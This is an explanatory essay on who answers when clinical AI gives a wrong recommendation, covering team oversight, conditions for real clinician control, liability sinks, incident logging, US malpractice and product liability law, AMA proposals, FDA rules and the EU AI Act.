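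People who write rules for AI usually want a "human in the loop", someone who can step in when the system goes wrong. Morgan and colleagues prefer "team in the loop", because the person who steps in at a hospital rarely works alone. Individuals bring their training, their licence and a duty to act when a patient is in danger. Team members also question each other. For example, a consultant who hears a junior doctor's plan asks for the reasons behind it, and can tell from the answers whether the junior has missed something. Professional regulators, training bodies and the hospital set the standards and investigate when somebody falls short.

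An AI recommendation mainly makes it harder for senior doctors to question their juniors' decisions. A consultant can ask a junior doctor why she chose a dose, but if she answers "the software suggested it", the consultant can't question the choice further unless she knows what the software based it on. Senior doctors also have good reasons to correct their juniors, who can then take on more of the work. But Morgan and colleagues suspect that individual clinicians have less incentive to find and correct an AI's mistakes.

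One remedy is to add data specialists to the team. However, a 2022 NHS report cited by Morgan and colleagues found that few of them held senior positions and that hospitals had trouble keeping them, partly because they were on administrative or clerical pay scales. The data specialist who is most likely to know that a dose recommender takes the patient's weight from the admission form may have no standing to say so on a ward round.

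This account draws on published literature about England and Wales. It is good at showing who has a duty, but it doesn't establish whether those people can carry it out. Morgan and colleagues call for more research on how teams oversee AI in practice.

### What real control requires

A clinician controls a decision only if she could have made a different one, for good reasons, in the time she had. Five conditions matter most, and the junior doctor on the invented round meets few of them fully:

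| Condition | What it means for a drug dose | The junior doctor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | Knowing the usual range and where the tool goes wrong | She may have forgotten the range, and nobody has told her where the tool gets the weight |
| Time | Enough to check before the drug reaches the patient | Perhaps thirty seconds |
| Access to the evidence | Seeing the data behind the number | The dose is on her screen, but the weight is on another page |
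| Authority to refuse | Being able to say no without permission or penalty | She can leave the order unsigned, though the senior doctor who assesses her is watching |
| A workable alternative | Another safe way to treat the patient now | A drug reference, or the senior doctor if she interrupts |

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. Full authority to refuse a dose is of little use to a doctor who has no way of knowing that the dose is wrong, and a nurse who knows it is wrong still needs somebody who will change the order.

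*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar test by Sterz and colleagues. Under this test, a person oversees an AI effectively if and only if she has the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control of herself (she isn't exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. "If and only if" is too strict for a ward, where a pharmacist with two minutes can oversee an AI less well than one with ten but better than one with none. The last two requirements still usefully add to the five conditions in the table, because a doctor at the end of a night shift could meet all five and still approve anything.

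Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading is very different from intensive care, but any hospital can calculate how much time staff would have for each AI output before it tells them to review those outputs.

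If the conditions are missing, a hospital can supply them or stop holding the clinician fully accountable. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, reached a similar conclusion after surveying 19 data scientists and interviewing 61 intensive care doctors and nurses. They argue that clinicians can be fully accountable only for an AI they can interpret, predict and control. If clinicians can't do this, and the AI is also less reliable than people, the hospital should stop using the AI for that task or move accountability away from its users.

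They suggest considering full automation when a reliable AI performs at least as well as people but clinicians can't interpret, predict or control it. A reviewer who can't tell good output from bad adds delay and takes the blame without making anyone safer. Their data scientists still wanted people to stay in charge of prescribing. One explained that AI would never prescribe alone "simply because they don't take legal liability". Liability is a reason to have a person sign the prescription, but it doesn't make that person better at catching a wrong dose.

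### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In this case, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology.

One of her examples is Three Mile Island, the nuclear accident that Perrow used to explain tight coupling. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed the reactor had too much water. No instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a pipe that set off the accident, and chose to keep the reactor running. Within two weeks,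 the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong. She objects that the public story left out the designers, managers and regulators who had set up the conditions for the mistake. A few famous accidents show how easily this can happen, since the last person to touch the controls is the easiest to find, but they can't show how often it does.

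In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) fear that hospitals will use doctors to draw liability away from everyone else who shaped an AI's advice, as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component. Suppose software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision. She may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its confident answer may make her doubt her own judgment. She answers for the result even though she had no part in building, testing or buying the software.

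They expect the doctor to suffer in other ways too. Clinicians often feel responsible for an accident even when the organisation was at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Many recover partly by learning from what happened. Learning is much harder if nobody can explain the AI's mistake, and the likely lesson is to stop using the AI.

This is a forecast about who will be blamed, made by researchers with a stake in the matter. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself in the paper's declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink". But clinicians seem to expect the same. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth in which NHS clinicians used several kinds of pretend AI. The clinicians and the actors playing their patients all agreed that the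 clinician would be liable whatever happened. A clinician who believes this has good reason to ignore the AI even when it is right.

### The limits of vigilance

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a *JAMA* commentary, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human review should not rely on clinicians simply paying attention, because people make mistakes and their watchfulness is unreliable. They recommend designing the work to make vigilance more effective, rather than asking for more of it.

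The difficulty grows as the AI improves. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 50 recommended doses a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days, after approving roughly a thousand safe ones, and she has to stay alert the whole time to catch it. If she misses it, an investigator who knows which dose was wrong will find it hard to believe that she didn't notice.

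Clinicians also have to fit oversight of AI around the rest of their work. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers, a professor at the university's business school, says that assistive AI risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar concern from a scholar named Price, who thinks that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded hospitals, have little room for careful oversight. For now, he would give them clear and limited duties, with training and support. In the long run, he wants regulators to test medical AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision.

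Price's long-term plan would at least stop regulators from approving a weak tool on the assumption that a doctor will catch its errors. A tool approved under it would still make some mistakes, and the patients it harmed would want to know who is responsible.

### Does a final human decision protect the patient?

The usual reply to these critics is that a clinician should make the final decision because a machine can't be held accountable for it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 paper on medical ethics, argues that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. AI does none of these, so a clinician can't transfer her accountability to it. A clinician can also consider the patient's fears and hopes, which may not be in the record.

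Many people seem to want a human in this role. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,514 Reddit posts raising concerns about AI in healthcare. Human oversight was the most common subject, at 31.6%, while only 1.7% dealt with personally identifiable information. Reddit users aren't typical patients, and a language model did most of the sorting.

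The ethical argument shows that if the AI can't be responsible, some person or organisation has to be, but it doesn't show that this must be the person who signed the order. A hospital can explain an error, apologise, pay compensation and change its software, often better than a junior doctor who saw one number on a screen. She could tell the family that she trusted the tool, but she couldn't explain why its number was wrong.

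The other half of the reply, that the final decision protects patients, can be tested. In the Imperial College simulation, intensive care physicians would have stopped most of the unsafe doses, so their authority to refuse would have prevented much harm. Those physicians had a patient in front of them and had already chosen a dose. Sign-off after the event, which many hospitals would find cheaper, has a weaker record of protecting patients.

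### Signing off an AI's work later

Google tested physician sign-off with a version of AMIE, its medical chatbot. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews a patient by text but doesn't tell them what is wrong or what to do. A second AI program checks each reply for individual medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note, with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient.

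A primary care physician later reads all this along with the full transcript. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Nothing reaches the patient without approval from the physician, who remains accountable for the decision.

The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and didn't know whether a person or the AI had written each note. The researchers told them to act as though they were responsible for the outcome.

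The AI's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases by automated scoring, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurses and assistants. Reviewers approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The review itself achieved less. Independent physicians compared the AI's diagnoses before and after the reviewers' edits:

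| Effect of the reviewer's edits on the AI's diagnoses | Cases |
|---|---|
| Better | 4 |
| No change | 43 |
| Worse | 13 |

The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and 10 of the nurses' and assistants'. One explanation is that the AI's diagnoses started out better and had less room to improve. The evaluators also thought the reviewer had made the right final decision in only half of the AI's cases. In 26 others, they thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately.

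Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that oversight did not reliably improve the results, but they give reasons not to dismiss it. Reviewers consistently corrected details that the AI had invented or misstated, and they often added urgent referrals or safety warnings, which a score for diagnosis doesn't measure. Evaluators and reviewers may also have disagreed about what good care is. The reviewers had no training for the task, and some complained that they couldn't ask the patient a question, which left them no workable option between approving the message and ordering another consultation.

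The study had no planted errors, so it can't show how often a reviewer would stop a dangerous plan. It also used a 2025 model and text-only conversations with actors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. Still, the study separates accountability from diagnostic accuracy, which people tend to conflate. Every simulated patient had an accountable physician, but there was little sign that the physician's approval made the diagnosis more accurate.

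Reviewers might contribute more if they read the transcript and wrote down their own diagnosis before opening the AI's. This would take some of the time the system saves. A hospital could require it for a random sample of cases, or for symptoms where a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

### Many hands

Sharing responsibility among more people creates the problem of many hands, even though it might seem fairer than placing it all on one person. So many people contribute to an outcome that nobody feels responsible beforehand or can fairly be blamed afterwards.

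On the invented round, each of the four could have a reasonable excuse. The junior doctor relied on approved software, the senior doctor assumed the junior had checked the dose, the pharmacist heard two doctors accept it, and the nurse received a signed order. If everyone's job is to check "the recommendation", each can honestly say somebody else was better placed to catch the mistake.

There is little evidence that sharing responsibility weakens it in teams using clinical AI. Skitka's two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, but the study didn't establish whether they did so because they felt less responsible. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, an interview study, one clinician said that being the only person to see a risk alert would be "a major liability". The clinician expected to be less exposed if a care team also saw the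 alert, or at least to share the duty to follow up. The patient gets several chances of a phone call if everyone on the team has that duty, but may get no call if each person feels less of it.

Another clinician in the study asked what would happen if an alert arrived while they were off sick and the patient died. Dividing the work can't solve this problem unless every duty also has a deputy.

Stanford Medicine (2025), summarising a *JAMA* report on AI, lists "shared responsibility" among developers, clinicians, regulators and patients as a priority. This is sensible as long as somebody writes down who does what. Otherwise, with so many people involved, it is hard to hold any one of them accountable. The first thing participants in the grading workshops wanted was a clear understanding of their role and tasks.

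It is better to give each person a different fact to check. The pharmacist could compare the dose with the usual range, while the nurse checks the recorded weight against the patient. Each then knows what they will be asked about afterwards, and they are less likely to both miss the same error. The named senior doctor still answers to the patient for the whole plan.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

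Clinicians and patient actors in the 2025 simulations both worried about disagreements between doctor and AI. Having the doctor decide first protects independence but doesn't remove the problem. Lawton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a doctor who then finds that the AI disagrees still faces the same choice.

Clinicians also differ on how much weight the AI deserves. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting skin cancer, found that some highly experienced clinicians consulted an AI when they were still unsure, much as they would ask a colleague, but disagreed about whether it was more expert than they were, equally expert or less expert. Two doctors on the same ward could therefore settle the same disagreement with the AI in opposite ways, and a junior doctor would have to guess which was right.

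When a clinician and an AI disagree, the one that is more accurate on average may still be wrong about the patient at hand, so always deferring to it would be consistent but sometimes mistaken. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on English law, argues that statistical superiority alone can't oblige a doctor to adopt an AI, and looks for a procedure to settle conflicts. The simplest procedure is to bring in a second clinician when the first one and the AI disagree, similar to what Zöller and colleagues suggested for diagnosis.

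Doctors and the AI could disagree often. Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 doses, 20 of them unsafe, and doctors object to 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones, as in the Imperial College simulation. They would ask for about 301 second opinions, of which 17 would concern an unsafe dose. The other three unsafe doses would get no second opinion because the doctor agreed with the AI.

A hospital could reduce the 301 by asking for a second opinion only when the two doses are far apart, for example by a factor of two. This would not help with the other three. AHRQ warns that clinicians may examine an AI's output less thoroughly when it confirms what they already suspect, so someone should also review a sample of cases where the clinician and the AI agree.

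The second clinician should assess the patient before hearing either answer, or at least before learning which one came from the AI. There may be no time for this on a ward round, so the rule also has to cover what the team does in the meantime. For the vasopressor, the team could start at the low end of the usual range and raise the dose while the nurse watches the blood pressure. Any member of the team should be able to ask for one quick check of the tool's inputs, after which the senior doctor decides. The check takes a few seconds if the objection is wrong, and the nurse doesn't have to win an argument about pharmacology to request it.

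### Who answers for the dangerous dose

Professional duties vary between countries and hospitals. The table shows one workable way to divide them for the invented round, assuming the dose was wrong because the weight was entered in pounds.

| | Duty | Power to stop the dose | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor (prescriber) | Sign only a dose she could justify without the tool, and ask for help if she can't | Leave the order unsigned | Her own dose, the dose she signed, and a reason if the two differ widely |
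| Bedside nurse | Compare the recorded weight with the patient, check the pump and watch the response | Decline to start the pump and call the senior doctor | Any objection, when she made it and who answered |
| Pharmacist | Compare the dose with the usual range, and check the data the tool used | Hold the order, or object aloud on the round | The calculation and the weight it used |
| Senior doctor | Settle disagreements, and answer to the patient and family for the plan | Overrule the tool or anyone on the team | The final decision and the objections to it |
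| Hospital | Test the tool on its own patients, provide time and staff, and reject implausible weights at entry | Set dose limits, or switch the tool off on every ward | Known faults, incidents, and how often staff accept or override the tool |
| Developer | State which data the tool uses and where it fails, and make it warn about odd inputs | Correct or withdraw the software in every hospital | Software versions, changes and fault reports from all customers |

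Each row should be read across, because a duty without the power to stop the dose, or without the evidence to carry it out, creates a moral crumple zone. If the hospital tells the nurse to "verify the AI's recommendation" but her screen doesn't show the patient's weight, she can be blamed for a check she had no means to do. A party with the power to act but no duty to do so leaves a gap. For example, the developer could warn every customer about the weight field, but may not do so unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

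In this case, the junior doctor should answer for signing a dose outside the usual range if she had a drug reference within reach and time to open it, but not for the wrong weight if the tool didn't display it. The senior doctor didn't enter the weight or choose the dose. He still owes the family an explanation because they know him to be in charge, but that doesn't mean the error was his fault.

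The person who typed the weight isn't in the table. They made a simple slip, perhaps hours earlier and in another department. The hospital could have caught it with a form that required the unit or compared the new weight with the last one. Because the hospital has more control over such slips than any individual, however careful, it should bear more of the responsibility for them.

### What logs and incident reviews must capture

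The easiest thing to record is that a junior doctor clicked "accept" on the AI's recommendation at 9.04. On its own, this record would lead an investigator to blame her as the person closest to the decision, as early headlines blamed the operators at Three Mile Island. A fair log also has to include what she could see and do at the time.

The software can record most of this automatically. It should save the recommendation, the model version, every input and its source, what appeared on the screen, and when the order went through. It has to keep the original inputs even after someone corrects them. If a nurse corrects a patient's weight to 68 kilograms at noon and the system overwrites the old value, an investigator will see a dose that doesn't match the recorded weight.

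People have to record the rest, including their reasons and any spoken objections. Morgan and colleagues warn that too much information can overwhelm the people meant to use it, so the hospital should ask for a written reason only when the stakes are high. It should ask for one whether the clinician accepts or rejects the advice, so that accepting isn't the easier choice.

Records also change behaviour. A clinician in the suicide-risk study said they needed to document why they had made a decision because of liability. Clinicians who write notes for that purpose will tend to protect themselves. The time between seeing a dose and signing it is also a risky measure, because two seconds may mean that a doctor didn't look or that she had already worked out the same dose. Staff will report near misses more freely if managers don't use the log to rank them.

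After an incident, the reviewers should first rerun the tool with the patient's correct weight. If it gives a safe dose, the fault lies in the data or the lack of a warning. If it doesn't, the model may be wrong. Either way, the clinicians involved can learn more than just to distrust the software.

To judge the junior doctor fairly, the hospital could show several of her colleagues the same screen and give them the same thirty seconds, without hinting that anything is wrong. If most of them sign the order, retraining her will change very little, but if most of them stop, she may need help with something specific, such as the usual dose range.

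The reviewers should also look for other affected patients. They can search for every adult whose recorded weight suddenly rose by a factor of about 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram, and check what the tool recommended for them. Some of those patients may still be on the ward. The developer needs the results too, because other hospitals may use the same admission form.

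## Who is liable, and what the law requires of human review

A hospital's incident review can establish why the tool recommended too much vasopressor. If the patient sues, a court has to decide who must pay her. Suppose the woman on the invented round survives, but the high dose cuts off the blood supply to her hand and she loses two fingers. She could sue the clinicians, the hospital and the software's maker, and would have to prove something different against each. The law is broadly similar in the United States and England.

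### The claim against the clinician

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. Duty is rarely in dispute. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in that field would have done in the same circumstances, and expert witnesses usually tell the court what that is. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their reasoning stands up to scrutiny.

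The experts would tell the court what starting doses doctors normally use. "The software suggested it" is a weak defence for a dose far outside that range, so the doctor's legal position depends heavily on whether the AI's advice was conventional:

| AI's dose | What the doctor does | The doctor's position if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Within the usual range | Follows it | Fairly safe, because other competent doctors would have given the same dose |
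| Within the usual range | Gives an unusual dose | Exposed, and the AI's advice is evidence against her |
| Outside the usual range | Follows it | Exposed, unless she had a good reason to think this patient needed it |
| Outside the usual range | Gives a usual dose | Fairly safe for now, even if the AI was right |

These incentives encourage doctors to reject strange recommendations, which would have saved the woman's fingers, but they also discourage doctors from following an AI that has correctly recognised an unusual patient.

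Courts have not settled how long the last row will remain accurate. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI. If most hospitals used a tool that had clearly outperformed doctors, a patient could argue that ignoring it was negligent. Doctors could then be sued for rejecting the tool's advice as well as for following it.

Causation can defeat a claim even when the mistake is obvious. The patient usually has to show that the overdose more likely than not caused her injury, and sepsis can destroy fingers without any overdose. Suppose a share r of similar patients lose fingers on the correct dose and a larger share R lose them on the high dose. If the overdose only ever adds injuries, the probability that it caused a particular patient's injury is:

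(R − r) / R

If, to use invented figures, the high dose raised the risk from 10% to 15%, the probability that it caused her loss would be one in three, and she would lose the case. If it raised the risk to 25%, the probability would be 60% and she would win. On this reasoning, the overdose has to more than double the risk. In the first case, 15 of every 100 overdosed patients would lose fingers, five of them because of the overdose, but none of the 15 could prove that the overdose was the cause. Courts don't always reason from statistics in this way, and some US states let patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome.

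### The claims against the hospital and the developer

An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, under a rule called vicarious liability. The patient can usually claim from the hospital if she proves that the junior doctor, nurse or pharmacist was negligent. But many senior doctors in the US are independent contractors, so the rule may not cover them.

A hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying unsuitable software or using an admission form that accepts 150 kilograms for a woman who weighs 68. A claim on this basis fits the invented case best, because it doesn't require anyone at the bedside to have been careless. It is less clear how much testing a court would expect before a hospital switches on an AI. A court would probably expect more if published evidence had already shown problems. After the 2021 Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis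 model, a hospital would have found it harder to argue that nobody could have known about the model's weaknesses.

The patient would sue the developer under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. She could argue that the design was defective because the tool accepted an implausible weight, or that the developer should have warned hospitals about where the weight came from. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a company that makes drugs or devices can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then responsible for using the warning. Federal law can also block some claims about devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding form of approval.

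*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2023 wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This is one case in one state, but it makes the fear of doctors becoming liability sinks more concrete.

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, said in an article in Medical Brief that patients may also be unable to find out how the AI works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. An alternative design is unusually easy to propose in the invented case, since anyone can suggest a warning when an adult's weight more than doubles overnight. If a neural network recommended the wrong dose for one patient in 500, that patient's lawyers would struggle to say how the developer should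 have built it. Cohen also expects the defendants to blame one another. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who wrote a report on the subject with him and others, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve such legal issues.

For now, clinicians and their employers are the most likely to pay damages. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says health care providers are liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Both can be right, because a hospital that deploys AI is among the companies Hilbert describes. But Hilbert was talking about AI systems in general,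 and the one medical case in Bettelheim's article went in the developer's favor.

### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published an issue brief on 29 October 2026 that seeks to shift some of this liability away from doctors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the brief gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to act as the safeguard between the AI and the patient when they don't control much of how others build and deploy it. The AMA described the brief as a call for clear accountability that would protect patients and support responsible innovation.

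The AMA had stated the principle behind it two weeks earlier, in guidance on AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that providers should assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The guidance isn't binding. In the invented round, it would put most of the blame for the wrong weight on the hospital and the developer rather than the junior doctor.

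On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates demanded legislation based on similar ideas. Bettelheim reports most of the demands, and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* also reports a demand to protect doctors who don't use an AI or don't follow it.

| Party | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Physician | No liability for harm from an AI product she used as intended, or for choosing not to use an AI or follow its advice |
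| Developer or vendor | Liability for defective products, with adequate insurance and disclosure of limitations and performance data |
| Hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a tool | Responsibility for harmful errors that result from the required use |

The protection for refusing advice would help with the dilemma in the earlier table, since a doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation wouldn't have to fear it later proving right. The AMA also makes a reasonable point about adoption in its comments on the White House's AI action plan, where it calls liability a top concern that makes physicians hesitant to use AI.

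The protection for using a tool "as intended" is more problematic. Suppose a developer discloses that 2% of its tool's recommended doses are wrong, and one of them harms a patient. The developer could argue that the tool worked as described, so it was not defective. The doctor used the tool as intended, and the hospital never required its use. Unless the legislation dealt with this, the patient might have nobody to claim from.

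Developers could also exploit the phrase. If the instructions tell doctors to verify every dose, a doctor who didn't verify one hasn't used the tool as intended and loses her protection. Developers would then have a reason to demand more checking than ward staff have time for. Lawmakers could prevent this by asking whether a competent doctor could have followed the instructions under normal working conditions.

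It may be equally hard to decide when a hospital "requires" a tool. Some hospitals let doctors override the AI but make it inconvenient. If such a hospital could call the tool voluntary, it would avoid liability while keeping most of the pressure on its doctors to follow the tool.

The AMA represents doctors, and other medical bodies have placed more of the responsibility on them. In Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors. He said the principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools, whereas the AMA favoured shared liability. A medical board can discipline a doctor but doesn't decide whether a patient receives compensation, though its rules may influence a court's view of what a competent doctor should do. The federation convened a new group in October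 2026 to develop recommendations on clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

### Contracts that move the bill

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the October brief also targets vendor indemnification clauses. If a hospital has agreed to indemnify a developer, meaning to cover its losses, and a court orders the developer to pay a patient $1 million, the hospital has to reimburse the developer. The patient still gets her money, but the company that could fix the software has less financial reason to do so.

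A developer can also indemnify the health care organisation that uses its tool. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, slides from a company that sells malpractice insurance to nurses, describes a buyer's market and advises health care organisations to bargain. It recommends asking the developer to indemnify them, carry adequate insurance, provide the information they need to monitor the tool, and set aside the disclaimers in its terms of use. An indemnity from a small company is worth little without insurance, because one large award could bankrupt the company.

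Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. Hospitals probably differ a great deal in bargaining power. A large hospital group can refuse to sign, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the standard contract. The junior doctor takes no part in these negotiations, although the contract may affect whether her hospital's insurer or the developer's pays for her mistake.

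The NSO slides also treat the chance to catch an error as part of a hospital's legal risk. This chance depends on how urgent the decision is and on the "extent of coupling", which seems to mean how little slack there is. A hospital that gives staff more time to check may therefore reduce both injuries and claims.

Hospitals and developers disagree about who should watch for faults after installation. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance because hospitals can't see inside many of the systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions are partly self-interested, and neither side can do the job alone. For example, a hospital can discover that its admission form mixes pounds with kilograms, but only the developer can see that the same error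 is occurring at 40 hospitals.

### Human review in US law

Courts apply liability law to the clinician after an injury. US legal requirements that apply before an injury focus more on the software than on the person reviewing its output.

The FDA's 2026 guidance explains when decision support escapes regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions, which come from a federal statute:

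1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, as opposed to advising the patient directly.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

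A mammography AI fails the first condition even if it explains its results well. Under the FDA's interpretation, the vasopressor recommender and a sepsis alarm both fail the fourth condition because the decisions they support are urgent.

The fourth condition concerns whether the software makes review possible, and doesn't require any doctor to do the review. A tool can satisfy it even if every doctor on the ward clicks "accept" without reading the explanation. If a tool fails the condition, the FDA regulates the tool, but that doesn't automatically require a person to check the tool's output.

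The exemption therefore relies on clinicians to review tools that the FDA doesn't assess before hospitals buy them. It assumes that a professional can examine a tool's reasoning. In the Imperial College simulation, however, physicians gave the explanations hardly any more attention when the advice was dangerous. The assumption may hold for a pharmacist comparing two antibiotics against a guideline, but it is much weaker for a risk score built from hundreds of measurements.

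A tool can also be classified as a device without anyone having assessed it. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, describes Epic's sepsis model as decision support that the FDA had not cleared and that only hospitals oversaw. Many hospitals had installed the model before the FDA set out its current position on sepsis alarms. According to Bettelheim, the agency is now considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

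States have been more direct about human oversight. Legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI measures in 2026, according to a count cited by KFF, and oversight in health care was among the most common subjects. Eight states limited insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based on AI alone. California passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI.

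"Independent judgment" in this sense is the freedom to disagree, which doesn't amount to an independent check. That freedom is still valuable to a nurse like Adam Hart, whose hospital told him to follow an alert he believed was dangerous.

Payment rules, however, may discourage human review. The AMA also runs the coding system that US insurers use to pay for medical services. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal for codes that would let hospitals bill for an algorithm's analysis of scans, laboratory results or heart tracings without a physician doing the underlying analysis. A billing code wouldn't exempt a tool from FDA clearance, but a hospital paid for the algorithm's work and not for the nurse's check has a financial reason to spend less on the check.

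### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Two of the Act's articles deal with human oversight of high-risk systems.

Article 14 is mainly a design rule for developers, who must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

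Article 14's requirement on automation bias is welcome but probably too weak on its own. The physicians in Pakistan missed many planted errors despite their 20 hours of AI training. A developer could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and claim to have complied. Showing the AI's dose only after the doctor has entered her own would do more to keep her judgment independent, but Article 14 doesn't require any particular order.

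Article 26 applies to organisations that use high-risk AI, including hospitals. According to Cognizant's summary, they must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also report serious incidents immediately to the developer and the authorities, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

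These are close to several of the conditions for real control over a decision. The article also requires "the necessary support" for the people doing the oversight, which could include enough time, but it doesn't mention time. A hospital that gave a pharmacist full training but only 15 seconds per dose could argue that it had complied, and a regulator or court would have to decide.

Both articles place their duties on organisations. This makes sense, because the developer decides what appears on the screen and the hospital decides how many people are on the ward. It also means a doctor can't fulfil the organisations' duties by signing more carefully.

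Most of these requirements do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing medical device law continues to apply in the meantime.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and migration work. No equivalent rule exists for a drug dose or a diagnosis. Two nurses often sign for a drug without checking it separately, so copying the rule into hospitals would help only if they could enforce separate checks.

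### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties but doesn't compensate an injured patient. She can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, a point that is uncertain in US law. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless.

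The directive also addresses most of the obstacles Cohen described. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can challenge these presumptions.

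In the EU, a developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. It also can't reduce what it owes that person merely because someone else, such as the doctor, contributed to the harm. A clause like the one in the Alabama case should therefore be much less useful against a patient there. Developers and hospitals can still argue about how to divide the cost between themselves.

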